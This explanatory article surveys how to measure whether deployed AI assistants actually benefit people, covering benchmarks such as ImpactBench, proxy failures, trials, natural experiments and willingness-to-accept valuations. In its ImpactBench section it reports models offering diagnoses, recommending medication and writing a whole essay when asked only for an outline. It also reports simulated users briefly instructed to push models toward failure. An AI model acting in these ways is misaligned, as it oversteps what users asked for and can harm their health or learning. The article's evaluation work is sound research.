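# Which real-world outcome indicators could show that a deployed AI benefits people

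## What separates an AI that performs well from one that benefits people?

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, the company's products have more than one billion weekly active users and are used by 2.5 million businesses. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. That number may be somewhat high, because a person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces this caveat to OpenAI's own research.

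Usage counts show that people use AI, but not that it makes them better off. Outcome indicators address that second question by measuring how people's lives are going, such as their health, income or loneliness. Most published figures about AI measure something else.

### Four kinds of measurement

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her heart has begun to race at night and asks whether she needs a doctor.

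*Capability* is what the underlying model can do under test conditions. Researchers write up cases like hers as exam questions and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. A standard set of such questions is called a benchmark. *Behaviour* is how the model responds in conversation, judged against what experts advise, including whether it asks about chest pain and new medicines and tells her which symptoms call for an ambulance. *Use and satisfaction* covers whether she returns the next evening and how she rates the answer. *Outcome* is whether she is healthier a month later than she would have been without the chatbot.

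A good result on any of these is weak evidence about the next. The exam question lists every relevant symptom, but the woman may not mention the decongestant she started last week, and a model that would have passed the exam may never ask. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) calls this variety in how people express their needs and act on what they read "user entropy." Benchmark designers remove it on purpose because it makes scores harder to compare, but it can also keep much of a model's knowledge from reaching users, as researchers found in a trial of the public's medical decisions.

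An AI can behave well without pleasing its users. If a chatbot tells a user to keep a symptom diary and book an appointment, she may find that tedious, rate the chatbot poorly and switch to a more soothing competitor. She may then rate the competitor highly, consult it every night and put off the visit that would have caught a treatable heart rhythm disorder. Conversely, a blunt answer that she disliked and never went back to may have sent her to the doctor in time.

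*Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) reports that developers commonly use static benchmarks, which test capability on fixed sets of items, to inform release decisions and marketing, even though these benchmarks predict performance in real settings poorly. Schwartz and Waters compare benchmarks to a clinical trial of a compound under tight controls, and argue that AI lacks the equivalent of epidemiology, which would follow what happens across many sites over time. They have a stake in that conclusion because their forum, FRAME, runs sponsored evaluations of AI in use. But the gap they describe is real. In one of their examples, a public-service chatbot may give accurate information but fail to help people with disabilities because they cannot use the format.

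### ImpactBench and the measurement of behaviour

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-developed test of behaviour. It brings together 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric covers one behaviour that a reader could spot in a transcript. Of these behaviours, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging a user to reflect on her own reasoning, and 349 are undesirable, such as making a value judgment on her behalf.

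No human users take part. For each metric, a language model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays the user for up to six turns, with private instructions to push the model under test towards failure. A third, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the transcript and judges whether the behaviour occurred. With ten models under test, this produced 48,540 conversations.

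The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. Scores varied much more between models for avoiding undesirable behaviours (29.8% to 68.4%) than for showing desirable ones (59.2% to 75.1%). Physical health, which includes the case of the woman with the racing heart, had one of the widest gaps, with 72.9% for desirable behaviours and 34.9% for avoiding undesirable ones. In many of those failures, the model offered a diagnosis, or recommended medication without a clinician's involvement. Learning scored worst, at 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended up writing the whole essay.

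The checks on these numbers are more thorough than is usual for a benchmark, but they leave some doubt. Nineteen outside experts reviewed conversations for 18 of the 809 metrics, and the automated judge matched their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. But the experts often disagreed with each other, and they considered the sample conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second overall behind GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same model family. That ranking may be fair, but it could also reflect a bias in the judge toward its own style.

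MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* states that its percentages do not estimate how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, because the simulated users press for failure. The team also tested models through programming interfaces, without the memory, safeguards and other features of a finished product. Every metric is also a proxy, a measure that stands in for the thing one cares about. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a metric for supporting users' agency does not mean a model has made anyone more autonomous, healthier or better at learning.

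A model's behaviour could have the opposite effect to the one the experts expect. ImpactBench can count naming a likely diagnosis as a failure, but a named diagnosis might persuade a woman facing a three-month wait for an appointment to seek care sooner. It might also lead another woman to skip the appointment altogether, and transcripts can't show which effect is more common. The public results make this limitation easy to forget because they give each model a letter grade under the heading "Overall Impact" (GPT-5.6 Luna received a B-).

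### When a proxy and an outcome part ways

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) gather 28 cases in which they see good scores alongside disappointing or harmful results. They sort the failures into three patterns.

*Proxy displacement* occurs when developers treat a convenient measure as if it were the goal. One American algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, but cost is a poor guide to need. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. Without that bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of automatic enrolments instead of 17.7%. Optimising for a proxy can also weaken its connection to the goal, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

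*Temporal collapse* means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots have reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but evidence of meaningful benefit at longer follow-up is weak and mixed. *Distributional concealment* means that a good average hides a group doing badly. Personalised learning software can raise average test scores while weaker students gain much less than stronger ones.

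The collection is a useful catalogue of ways AI can go wrong, but it can't show how often that happens, because Mondal and Bhardwaj looked for cases where scores and results diverged. Several of the systems, including the cost algorithm, a sepsis alarm and a tool for predicting reoffending, are not generative AI. Some entries rest on inference. The one on AI-written summaries, for example, cites research on how memory works and reasons that such summaries "plausibly" interfere with memory. The paper is also careless in places. It refers to 28 cases, then 25, then 24. The main text reports that the sepsis alarm missed 67% of sepsis cases, but the appendix describes the alarm's outside validation as high or reasonable.

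### Better off than what?

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure what they call utility, the change in a person's ability to reach her goals because she used the AI:

*utility = capability after use − capability before use*

They describe this as a counterfactual change. A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the AI, and the person's condition beforehand is often a poor substitute for it. Their definition also allows a closer substitute, the person's unassisted ability at the same later date. Suppose the woman rates her symptoms at 6 out of 10 when she first opens the chatbot and at 3 a month later, an improvement of 3 points. But palpitations often fade by themselves, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. If she would have been at 2 without the chatbot, it left her 1 point worse off.

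Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a chatbot, so researchers compare groups of people. Comparing users with non-users can mislead because of confounding, in which a third factor affects both AI use and the outcome. For example, if younger people use chatbots more and also have healthier hearts, users would look healthier even if the chatbots did nothing. A randomised trial avoids this by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not. The two groups then differ on average only in their assignment, so a difference in later health too large to be luck is the effect of that assignment.

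Studies report such differences on many scales, so researchers often convert them into standard deviations (SD) to compare them. The SD measures how much scores typically vary between people. On a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

An effect of 0.1 SD is small for any one person. It would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2 points, then 0.1 SD is 0.2 points, which is the average gain if one person in five moves up one point and the rest stay the same. Most people would not notice such a change in themselves, but it can still matter across a population. If everyone's score rose by 0.1 SD, the share of people below the line that used to mark the worst-off tenth would fall from 10% to about 8.4%, or about 16 million fewer people per billion.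 A harm of the same size would add a similar number.

### Three accounts of benefit

Which outcome to measure depends on what it means to benefit someone. Three accounts of benefit are in common use, each with its own data.

On one account, people benefit when they get what they want, which researchers can measure by what people keep using, what they pay for, and how much money they would demand to give it up. This leaves the judgement to users, who know their own aims better than a researcher does. But users choose based on what they believe, and someone who came for reassurance has no way of telling that the reassurance was mistaken. People also keep up habits they would rather drop.

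On another account, people benefit when they *feel better*. This can be measured with surveys of mood, anxiety, loneliness and life satisfaction, ideally repeated with the same people. Such surveys can reveal harm that people's choices don't, since a person may keep using a product that makes her miserable. But the woman whose chatbot wrongly calmed her does feel better, at least until her disorder gets worse.

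The remaining account looks at whether people *do better* in health, income, skill and relationships. Its indicators include medical records, earnings, tests that people sit without AI, and time with friends. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, base a version of it on the "capabilities approach" of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges a life by what the person is able to do and be. They propose that an organisation pick the capabilities that match the purpose of the field where it deploys the AI, choose metrics for each, and enter the results on a "Human Impact Scorecard". One objection is that somebody other than the user then decides what counts as a good life. Jenkins and Nericcio reply that a list of capabilities as broad as bodily health and freedom of affiliation leaves room for most reasonable views.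 This reply is persuasive about which capabilities to list, but less so about how to weigh them against each other. A scorecard may show that a worker has more income and less skill, and people will disagree about whether she has gained.

The choice of account also changes how much usage figures show about benefit. A billion people returning every week is direct, though imperfect, evidence of benefit if benefit means getting what one wants. If it means doing better, the figure shows only how many people the AI could be helping or harming.

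That last kind of outcome measure works best on narrow questions. Jenkins and Nericcio consider even "machine learning for medical applications" too broad to assess, and would narrow it to a specific type of skin cancer with a well-understood prognosis. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to assess, because the woman with the racing heart may also use it to draft a complaint to her landlord, to help her son with fractions and for company at night.

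## How can AI's effect be told apart from other causes?

Imagine that AI has no effect at all on loneliness, and that a survey questions 1,000 people, of whom 300 are lonely. Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so 60% of them use AI, compared with 30% of the other 700. That gives four groups:

| | Use AI | Do not use AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Not lonely | 210 | 490 | 700 |
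| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

Among AI users, 180 out of 390 (46%) are lonely, compared with 120 out of 610 non-users (20%). The loneliness came first and led people to AI, which researchers call reverse causation. But a newspaper could truthfully report that AI users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, and many readers would wrongly conclude that AI isolates people.

Surveys of real users also leave the cause unclear. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), by Roy Perlis of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, found that daily AI use was associated with depressive symptoms, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. AI may have made some people more depressed, but depressed people may also have turned to AI more often.

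### What adjusting for earlier loneliness can fix

One remedy is to measure loneliness twice, for example in January, before anyone starts using AI, and again in June. Researchers then compare only people who gave the same answer in January. If 80% of the people who were lonely in January are still lonely in June, whether or not they used AI, that is 144 of the 180 users and 96 of the 120 non-users. The comparison no longer shows a false effect, because the rate is the same in both groups.

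Adjusting for earlier loneliness works only if nothing that happens after January affects both AI use and loneliness. Suppose that 100 of the 700 people who were not lonely go through a breakup in February. Sixty of them turn to AI, and by June half of the users and half of the non-users are lonely. Of the other 600, 150 use AI, and 4% of users and non-users alike become lonely. Among all 210 users, 30 + 6 = 36 are now lonely, or 17%. Among the 490 non-users, 20 + 18 = 38 are lonely, or 8%. Users look about twice as likely to become lonely, even though AI had no effect and the researchers adjusted for earlier loneliness.

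Asking about breakups would solve this problem, but no questionnaire covers everything that might lead someone to use a chatbot. Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If people had already used AI for a year before January and it had made them lonelier, their January scores would include that harm, and adjusting for those scores would remove part of it from the estimate.

Tracking people's behaviour for longer before they start using an AI helps somewhat to separate its effect from other causes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared social media posts by users of AI companions with posts by other people, before and after the users took up a companion. The trends in the two groups' posts did not systematically diverge beforehand, which makes it less likely that the users were already in a slow decline. But a breakup could still have led someone both to download a companion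 and to write sadder posts.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

Random assignment accounts for breakups and other influences that researchers don't ask about, but only when estimating the effects of what they assign at random. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked.

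*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detected no significant effects of these conditions on loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, including more loneliness. The amount of use was not assigned, but the analysis adjusted for loneliness at the start, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the January-to-June comparison.

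An earlier version from March 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did report some effects of the conditions, including that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text. That analysis held daily use constant, even though the conditions affected it. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Holding daily use constant undoes some of the randomisation, because at six minutes a day it compares typical users of the expressive voice with people who are keener than most text users.

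The trial had no group without AI, so it compares ways of using ChatGPT and can't show whether ChatGPT itself helped or harmed people. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the drop. The trial is also weak evidence about heavy use, because participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and the different voices changed that average by less than two minutes. MIT Media Lab cautions that changes in wellbeing may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

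### Ash and recovery without treatment

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, for four weeks. The study had no comparison group. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. Users were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home on slightly more days. The improvements ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations.

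People may have turned to Ash when they felt worst and then recovered on their own. Even someone whose underlying state stays the same will usually score higher after an unusually low score, which is called regression to the mean. The Ash data allow a rough estimate of this effect. Users' life satisfaction at the start had a correlation of about 0.53 with their life satisfaction four weeks later. If they were ordinary people in a bad month, they should on average recover a little under half of their shortfall without any help. They started 1.7 points below the international average of 6.7 that Van Swearingen and colleagues cite, so they would gain about 0.8 points, compared with the 0.5 they actually gained.

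Ash may still have helped. Many of its users have probably been unhappy for years, and such people would recover less on their own. But an improvement of this size could easily have happened without the chatbot, and Van Swearingen and colleagues concede that regression to the mean or natural recovery may explain part of it.

Another problem is that the sample includes only people who answered the survey again in week 4. They used Ash more than a random sample of its users did, and anyone who gave up because Ash made them feel worse is missing. Users who came back on more days also improved more, but they may have kept coming back because they felt better. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the lead researcher received a stipend from it.

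A comparison group would have answered most of these objections. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, randomly assigned people to either the app or a control group and tracked both groups for six weeks. Its analysis counted everyone in their assigned group, however little they used the app, so the app could not appear beneficial merely because unhappy users had lost interest in it.

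### The case of hormone replacement therapy

Confounding can make a product look better or worse than it is. In the 1980s and 1990s, observational studies often found that women who took hormone replacement therapy after menopause had a third to a half less heart disease than women who didn't. Many doctors came to prescribe hormones partly to protect the heart.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. It stopped this trial in 2002, after about five years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones had about 29% more coronary heart disease, roughly 7 extra cases a year per 10,000 women. They also had more strokes, blood clots and breast cancer, but fewer hip fractures and colorectal cancers.

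The women who had chosen hormones in the earlier studies tended to be wealthier and healthier to begin with, which explains part of the contradiction. Age probably explains some of the rest. Most of those women had started hormones around menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average, and the treatment may be riskier for older arteries. Many observational studies also enrolled women who were already taking hormones, so they missed women who had a heart attack or stopped treatment soon after starting.

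Surveys of current AI users leave out people who tried a chatbot, had a bad experience and stopped. Users may also look worse off than non-users because they were already lonelier, or better off because they have higher incomes or more education.

### Experiments that control who has access

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop using a product for a time, choosing at random who stops. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 ChatGPT users in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. The key assumption is that briefly giving up AI has the opposite effect to using it, which may be wrong. People may miss AI for two weeks and then adapt, so the experiment would make it look more valuable than it is. A skill or friendship that faded over two years may also not recover in two weeks, which would hide a harm. The experiment also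 leaves out people who would refuse to give up AI for the payment, and participants know whether they have stopped using it.

Researchers can also offer AI to a random half of a group. They then compare everyone who received the offer, including people who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Suppose the offer raises the share of people using AI by 50 percentage points and average wellbeing by 0.05 SD. The effect on the people whom it persuaded to use AI is then 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 SD. This calculation assumes that the offer affects wellbeing only through use, so it would be wrong if a free subscription improved the wellbeing of people who never used it. The result applies only to people whom the offer persuades, not to those who would have used AI anyway.

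*Generative AI in Action* (2026) applied this method to customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of whom received access to an AI assistant. Using the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 27.6% and the length of chats by 4.1%. Customers rated the service 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. But objective service quality, which concerns whether the customer's problem was solved, did not improve, and a company that tracked only speed and ratings would have missed this.

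AI companies are well placed to run their own experiments. When they launch a feature, they can withhold it from a random group of users, called a *holdback group*, for several months and survey users with and without it about their lives. This assumes that people in the holdback group don't get the same feature elsewhere, but someone who lacks it in ChatGPT may find it in Google's Gemini. The experiment also measures the effect of only one feature, which may be much smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

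Outsiders can't analyse such an experiment unless the company shares who was in which group. The petition website Change.org tested an AI writing tool on some of its users for 26 weeks in 2023. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) excludes those weeks from its analysis because the researchers didn't know which users had the tool.

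### Staggered releases

Corpus and colleagues then studied the launch that followed. Change.org gave the finished tool to everyone in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. This staggered launch is a natural experiment, an outside event that changes access to AI for reasons unrelated to how users are doing.

A before-and-after comparison would mix the tool's effect with the effects of anything else that changed that autumn, so the researchers subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries. For example, if the share of petitions that attracted a comment fell by 4 percentage points in those countries and by 1.5 in Australia, the estimated effect would be −2.5 points. This method, *difference-in-differences*, assumes that all the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool. Nobody can check that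 directly, but Corpus and colleagues found that the trends had been parallel before the tool existed.

Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more similar. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to be clearer in quality and more persuasive on average, but the petitions did no better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the true effect may well be zero. Better text was a poor proxy for what petitioners wanted, and even comments and signatures don't show that a petition changed a decision.

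Other AI products have offered fewer such opportunities. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studies programmers who took up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. As a check, the study assigned the programmers false adoption dates a year too early and, as it should, found no effect. This check can't rule out that programmers may have adopted the tool just as they began a project that would have changed their work anyway. The paper names three kinds of event that could separate the tool's effect from the project's: region-by-region releases of Claude's free version, price changes, and cut-offs for who qualifies for an institution's subscription.

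### Outages

When ChatGPT fails without warning, millions of people lose access at once, for reasons unrelated to their own lives. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used such outages to find out whether investors rely on ChatGPT. According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works, trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

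*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares trading during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Each share is compared with itself, much as patients are in self-controlled studies of medicines.

Both studies rely on outages being unrelated to anything else that affects trading. This is mostly plausible, but heavy demand can cause an outage, and demand for ChatGPT may rise on days with a lot of financial news. Such news also increases trading, so it would tend to hide some of the drop in trading during outages.

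A fall in trading during an outage shows that people were using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better investors. Outage studies are also of limited use for measuring wellbeing. If researchers happened to be asking people about their mood several times a day, they could see whether it changed during an outage, but a few hours without a chatbot will hardly change anyone's health, income or friendships.

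### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A national ban can last long enough to affect more than a day's work. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Several research groups compared Italy with its neighbours, but they did not all reach the same conclusion.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It covered the period from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut Italians' productivity, measured by new projects and contributions of code, by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing projects rose by 9.6%. Less experienced programmers gained the most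 productivity from ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found nearly the opposite for less experienced programmers. They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it began. On the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italians were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work rose too. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a sizeable but brief fall in output, which ended as Italians found ways around the block.

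The two papers use different comparison countries and measures of output, but their main difference is the period they cover. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short for measuring software output, because people design, write and test software over weeks. This is a good reason to prefer their estimate for lasting effects. However, their longer period also leaves more time for other events to affect Italy but not France or Portugal. Each study includes tens of thousands of programmers, but only one country had a ban, so any other change in Italy that April could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

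The ban also didn't fully cut off Italians' access to AI. Some used virtual private networks to get around it, and GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they were unlikely to have changed the results much. Even so, the ban can only show the effect of losing one chatbot in 2023, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

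The ban also disrupted financial analysts' work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that their forecasts became less accurate and that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market. Like the GitHub studies, this paper is about work, so it doesn't show whether Italians were happier or healthier that month.

### Age limits and sudden model changes

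An age limit creates two groups who are nearly the same age but have different access. In October 2025, Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters, announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats by late November. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over 18. This assumes that nothing else relevant changes at that birthday, which is doubtful because many people finish school or leave home around then. It would be better to check whether the gap in outcomes between 17- and 18-year-olds changed when the rule took effect, though this would still depend on users being truthful about their age. No published study appears to have compared people on either side of an AI age limit.

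Companies also change or withdraw models suddenly, which distresses some users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 such events, including shutdowns and new restrictions. The researchers used software to detect signs of distress in 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities devoted to the products, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider changes in mood. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feelings rose immediately after the events.

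This design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the change, and that the same sort of people kept posting. The second assumption is unlikely to hold after a controversial change, because upset users have more reason to post than contented ones. Do and colleagues also included a change only if the companion had disappeared completely or there was already evidence that users had reacted badly, so the events were partly selected for a rise in distress.

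Even a flawless version would measure the harm of losing a companion, not the effect of having one. People might grieve because the companion had improved their lives or because they had come to depend on it at the expense of other relationships. Distress in the first two weeks fits both explanations, and only a longer study could show how users fared once they had adjusted.

### Why national averages reveal so little

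National surveys of wellbeing seem to offer a way around all this, because they cover users and non-users alike. The difficulty is that they dilute AI's effect. Suppose that 56% of adults use AI and that it raises each user's wellbeing by 0.10 SD, with no effect on anyone else. The national average then rises by

0.56 × 0.10 = 0.056 SD.

On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2 points, that is about 0.11 points.

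A large survey can detect a change this small. If one survey questions 10,000 randomly chosen people before AI arrives and another questions 10,000 afterwards, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by luck, is

√(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.014 SD.

The change is four times as large as that, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. But prices, elections, epidemics, a hard winter or a switch from telephone to online interviews can also move the average by 0.056 SD. Interviewing more people reduces the error due to luck but doesn't separate AI's effect from these other causes.

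Comparing one year with the next makes attribution a little easier, because fewer other things change, but makes the effect harder to detect. If the share of adults using AI rises from 46% to 56% in a year, the same effect of 0.10 SD per user moves the average by only 0.01 SD, which is less than the standard error. Detecting that change with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 157,000 people in each survey. If AI helps half of its users by 0.10 SD and harms the other half equally, the national average doesn't change.

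### Effects on people who do not use AI

AI can also affect people who don't use it. The calculations so far have assumed that it has no such effects, which are called *spillovers*. Bonabi and colleagues cite research by Burtch and colleagues, who found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. Programmers who don't use AI therefore have fewer new answers to read there. Spillovers can also be good, for instance when a programmer uses AI to improve free software that others rely on.

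Spillovers distort comparisons between AI users and non-users because AI affects non-users too. For example, if AI led users to call their friends less often, users might become lonelier by 0.10 SD and their friends who don't use AI by 0.05 SD. Comparing the two groups would give a difference of 0.05 SD, half the true effect on users. With 56% of adults using AI, the average adult would be lonelier by 0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.078 SD, which is also more than the 0.05 SD difference between the groups.

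*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines whether people now say more of the words that ChatGPT overuses than they would have without it. It estimates this baseline by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. This works only if ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, which is hard to guarantee because it may be changing speech in general. The analysis therefore excludes close synonyms and keeps only comparison words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor avoids.

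For outcomes such as loneliness, researchers can reduce the problem by giving AI to some whole schools, workplaces or towns and not to others. Friends and colleagues then mostly fall into the same group, so the comparison includes much of the effect users have on one another. National bans and country-by-country releases have the same advantage, but they provide only a few groups to compare.

### The shrinking supply of non-users

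All these comparisons need people who aren't using AI, and they are becoming harder to find. Those who remain are also likely to differ more from users, since someone who avoids AI when most colleagues use it may be unusually wary of technology or have an unusual job. Zhao and colleagues expect the growing scarcity of non-users to make experiments that introduce people to AI more difficult, and see deactivation as an increasingly necessary alternative. However, deactivation experiments need participants who are willing to stop using AI.

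METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, has run into this problem. In early 2025 it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a new experiment, again randomly choosing which tasks programmers could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that more programmers declined to take part this time because they didn't want to work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

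The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Among programmers who returned from the first study, AI made tasks an estimated 18% faster, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of its size.

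## Does the money people would want for giving up AI measure its benefit?

Economists can put a value on AI without finding non-users. They ask users how much money they would want to give it up. The smallest payment a person would take is her *willingness to accept* (WTA). If she would go without AI for a month for $30 but not for $29, her WTA is $30.

WTA is a way to measure *consumer surplus*, the value people place on a product beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a chatbot is worth $50 a month to someone who pays $20 for it. Her surplus is $30, which is also the smallest payment that would persuade her to stop, because stopping saves her the $20 fee. If the chatbot were free, her surplus would be the full $50.

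Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, counts products at the prices people pay, so it misses nearly all of that $50. It can even fall when people gain. If someone has a free chatbot translate a letter instead of paying a translator $40, she saves $40 and still gets her translation, but GDP falls by $40. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* describes an alternative called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which measures how much consumers gain from products, including free ones.

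### How the Stanford survey values AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. The survey showed each person one sum, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

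A single yes or no reveals only whether someone's WTA is below or above the offer. But the share of people who accept rises with the offer, and the researchers fitted a curve to those shares, known as a logit curve:

*share accepting p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))*

The answers determine α and β. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, raising the offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect on the odds of acceptance as raising it from $100 to $200.

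The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. At that point α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is e^(−α/β), which came to $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve of people who *refuse*, from $0 up to the highest offer:

*mean WTA = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ (share refusing p dollars) dp = $124.50*

The area gives the mean because someone with a WTA of $30 refuses every offer below $30 and so adds $30 to the total. Someone who would refuse $500 adds only $500, even if she would want more.

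To get a national figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion a year.

The number of users is 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64, so it leaves out older people. The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean valuation of $98 and 98.78 million users, gives $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users and $5 billion from the interaction between the two.

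Nguyen, who worked on the survey, also runs an online tracker that estimates the figure at $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the latest growth came from new users. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes members of the same team, who had earlier estimated the figure at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue for four leading AI providers.

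### Why the mean is eleven times the median

If every user valued AI at the median of $11.48, the annual total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The rest comes from users who value it much more. Of the people offered $500 to give up AI, 12% refused. Counting each of them at $500 contributes 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean of $124.50, or nearly half.

The published median and mean are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve, which has a β of about 0.41. It implies these refusal rates:

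| Offer for one month without AI | Share of users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

At $500, the curve is well above the 12% of people who refused the offer. Only about 270 people saw that offer, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The curve may therefore overstate how many users value AI very highly.

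The curve also falls so slowly that the mean depends heavily on the cap the researchers choose. A cap of $200 gives a mean of about $64 and a national total of $89 billion. If the curve continues in the same way, a cap of $1,000 gives a mean of about $200 and a total of $279 billion, and with no cap the mean would be infinite. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 cap conservative because some people would want more. It does undercount those people's valuations, but the $172 billion total is still partly a result of choosing $500 as the top offer.

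The median is less sensitive to these choices. It rose from $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 to $3.39 in July 2025 and $11.48 in March 2026. So the typical user values AI much more than before, but still at less than a basic subscription costs.

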